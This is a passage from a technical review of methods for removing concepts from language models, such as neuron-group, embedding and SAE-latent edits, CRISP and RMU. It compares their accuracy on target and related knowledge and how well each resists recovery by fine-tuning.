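With $\delta = 1$, this removes only the part of the neuron's output that lies along $f$. For example, if $w_j = (3, 4)$ and $f = (1, 0)$, the edited neuron writes $(0, 4)$, whereas zero ablation would leave $(0, 0)$. A polysemantic neuron can therefore keep much of what it contributes to other features. Suslik and colleagues similarly edit the neurons' input weights, often with a $\delta$ above 1 because it removes more of the concept.

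Their other method, EMBER, edits the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it first enters the model. It finds directions shared by the embeddings of tokens such as "Harry" and "Hogwarts" and subtracts them from those embeddings only. The table shows percentage accuracy on Gemma 2 2B. Related subjects are topics close to the target, such as other fantasy novels when the target is Harry Potter.

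| Edit | Target, multiple choice | Related, multiple choice | Related, open questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 89.2 | 81.9 | 54.2 |
| RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 46.0 | 50.3 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 70.9 | 41.9 | 52.6 |
| Neuron groups | 43.7 | 69.9 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| Embeddings | 49.4 | 86.4 | 77.1 | 53.7 |
| Embeddings and neuron groups | 37.7 | 77.8 | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| Embeddings and CRISP | 29.2 | 82.0 | 69.1 | 53.2 |

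CRISP lowered MMLU scores by less than two points but halved accuracy on open questions about related subjects, so the edit would have looked precise on MMLU alone.

CRISP removed more of the target knowledge than editing neuron groups did, and it lowered MMLU scores less. But CRISP fine-tunes the model with a loss term that helps preserve its behavior on other text, while the neuron edit changes the weights directly, so this comparison doesn't show that latents are better units to edit. Adding the embedding edit made both methods remove more of the target knowledge and preserve more of the related knowledge.

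The direction of the embedding edit also matters. When Suslik and colleagues added random noise of the same size to the same tokens, accuracy on the target fell only to 62.2%, compared with 49.4% for the chosen directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76.9% and 45.8%. The edit changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary, but it can do obvious damage there. After the embedding and neuron edits had removed Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck repeating itself when asked to suggest a romantic film.

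The combined edit to embeddings and neuron groups was also the hardest to undo. Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on text about the target that did not contain the test answers. In Llama, accuracy on the target returned to 76% after CRISP and 70% after RMU, not far below the original 84%. After the combined edit, it reached only 35%. The model seems to have used the latents that CRISP suppresses more to access the knowledge than to store it.

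### Which improvements depend on latents

The best evidence for better units comes from studies that change only the units. SAEParate did this for images. In language models, Fereidouni and colleagues applied APP to both latents and residual coordinates and found the latents more specific. Hatua and colleagues also kept their rule fixed, but reconstruction error makes their result harder to interpret. None of these experiments included MLP neurons.

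The dynamic guardrail and ordinary clamping both clamp latents of ordinary SAEs, so better units don't explain why the guardrail performs better. The guardrail checks the input with a classifier, which a researcher could also use to decide when to suppress MLP neurons. A linear probe might be a better classifier, since no first-letter latent performed as well as a probe.

Neurons, like latents, can be selected by their effect. The logit lens works on a neuron's output vector as well as on a latent's decoder direction, and the gradient formula applies to any edit. Li and Subramani chose both MLP neurons and latents by attribution, and the two were about equally specific. But attribution may not always find the best neurons, since it missed all four controlling neurons in *Leverage Is Not Reach*.

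A good check on the input would also make the choice of unit, such as latents or neurons, less important, because the model would run unedited on unrelated inputs such as a geography question. The choice would still matter when the edit is applied, including on harmless questions close to the target, such as a student asking how vaccines work. More precise units could reduce the damage there, but the guardrail study did not test this.
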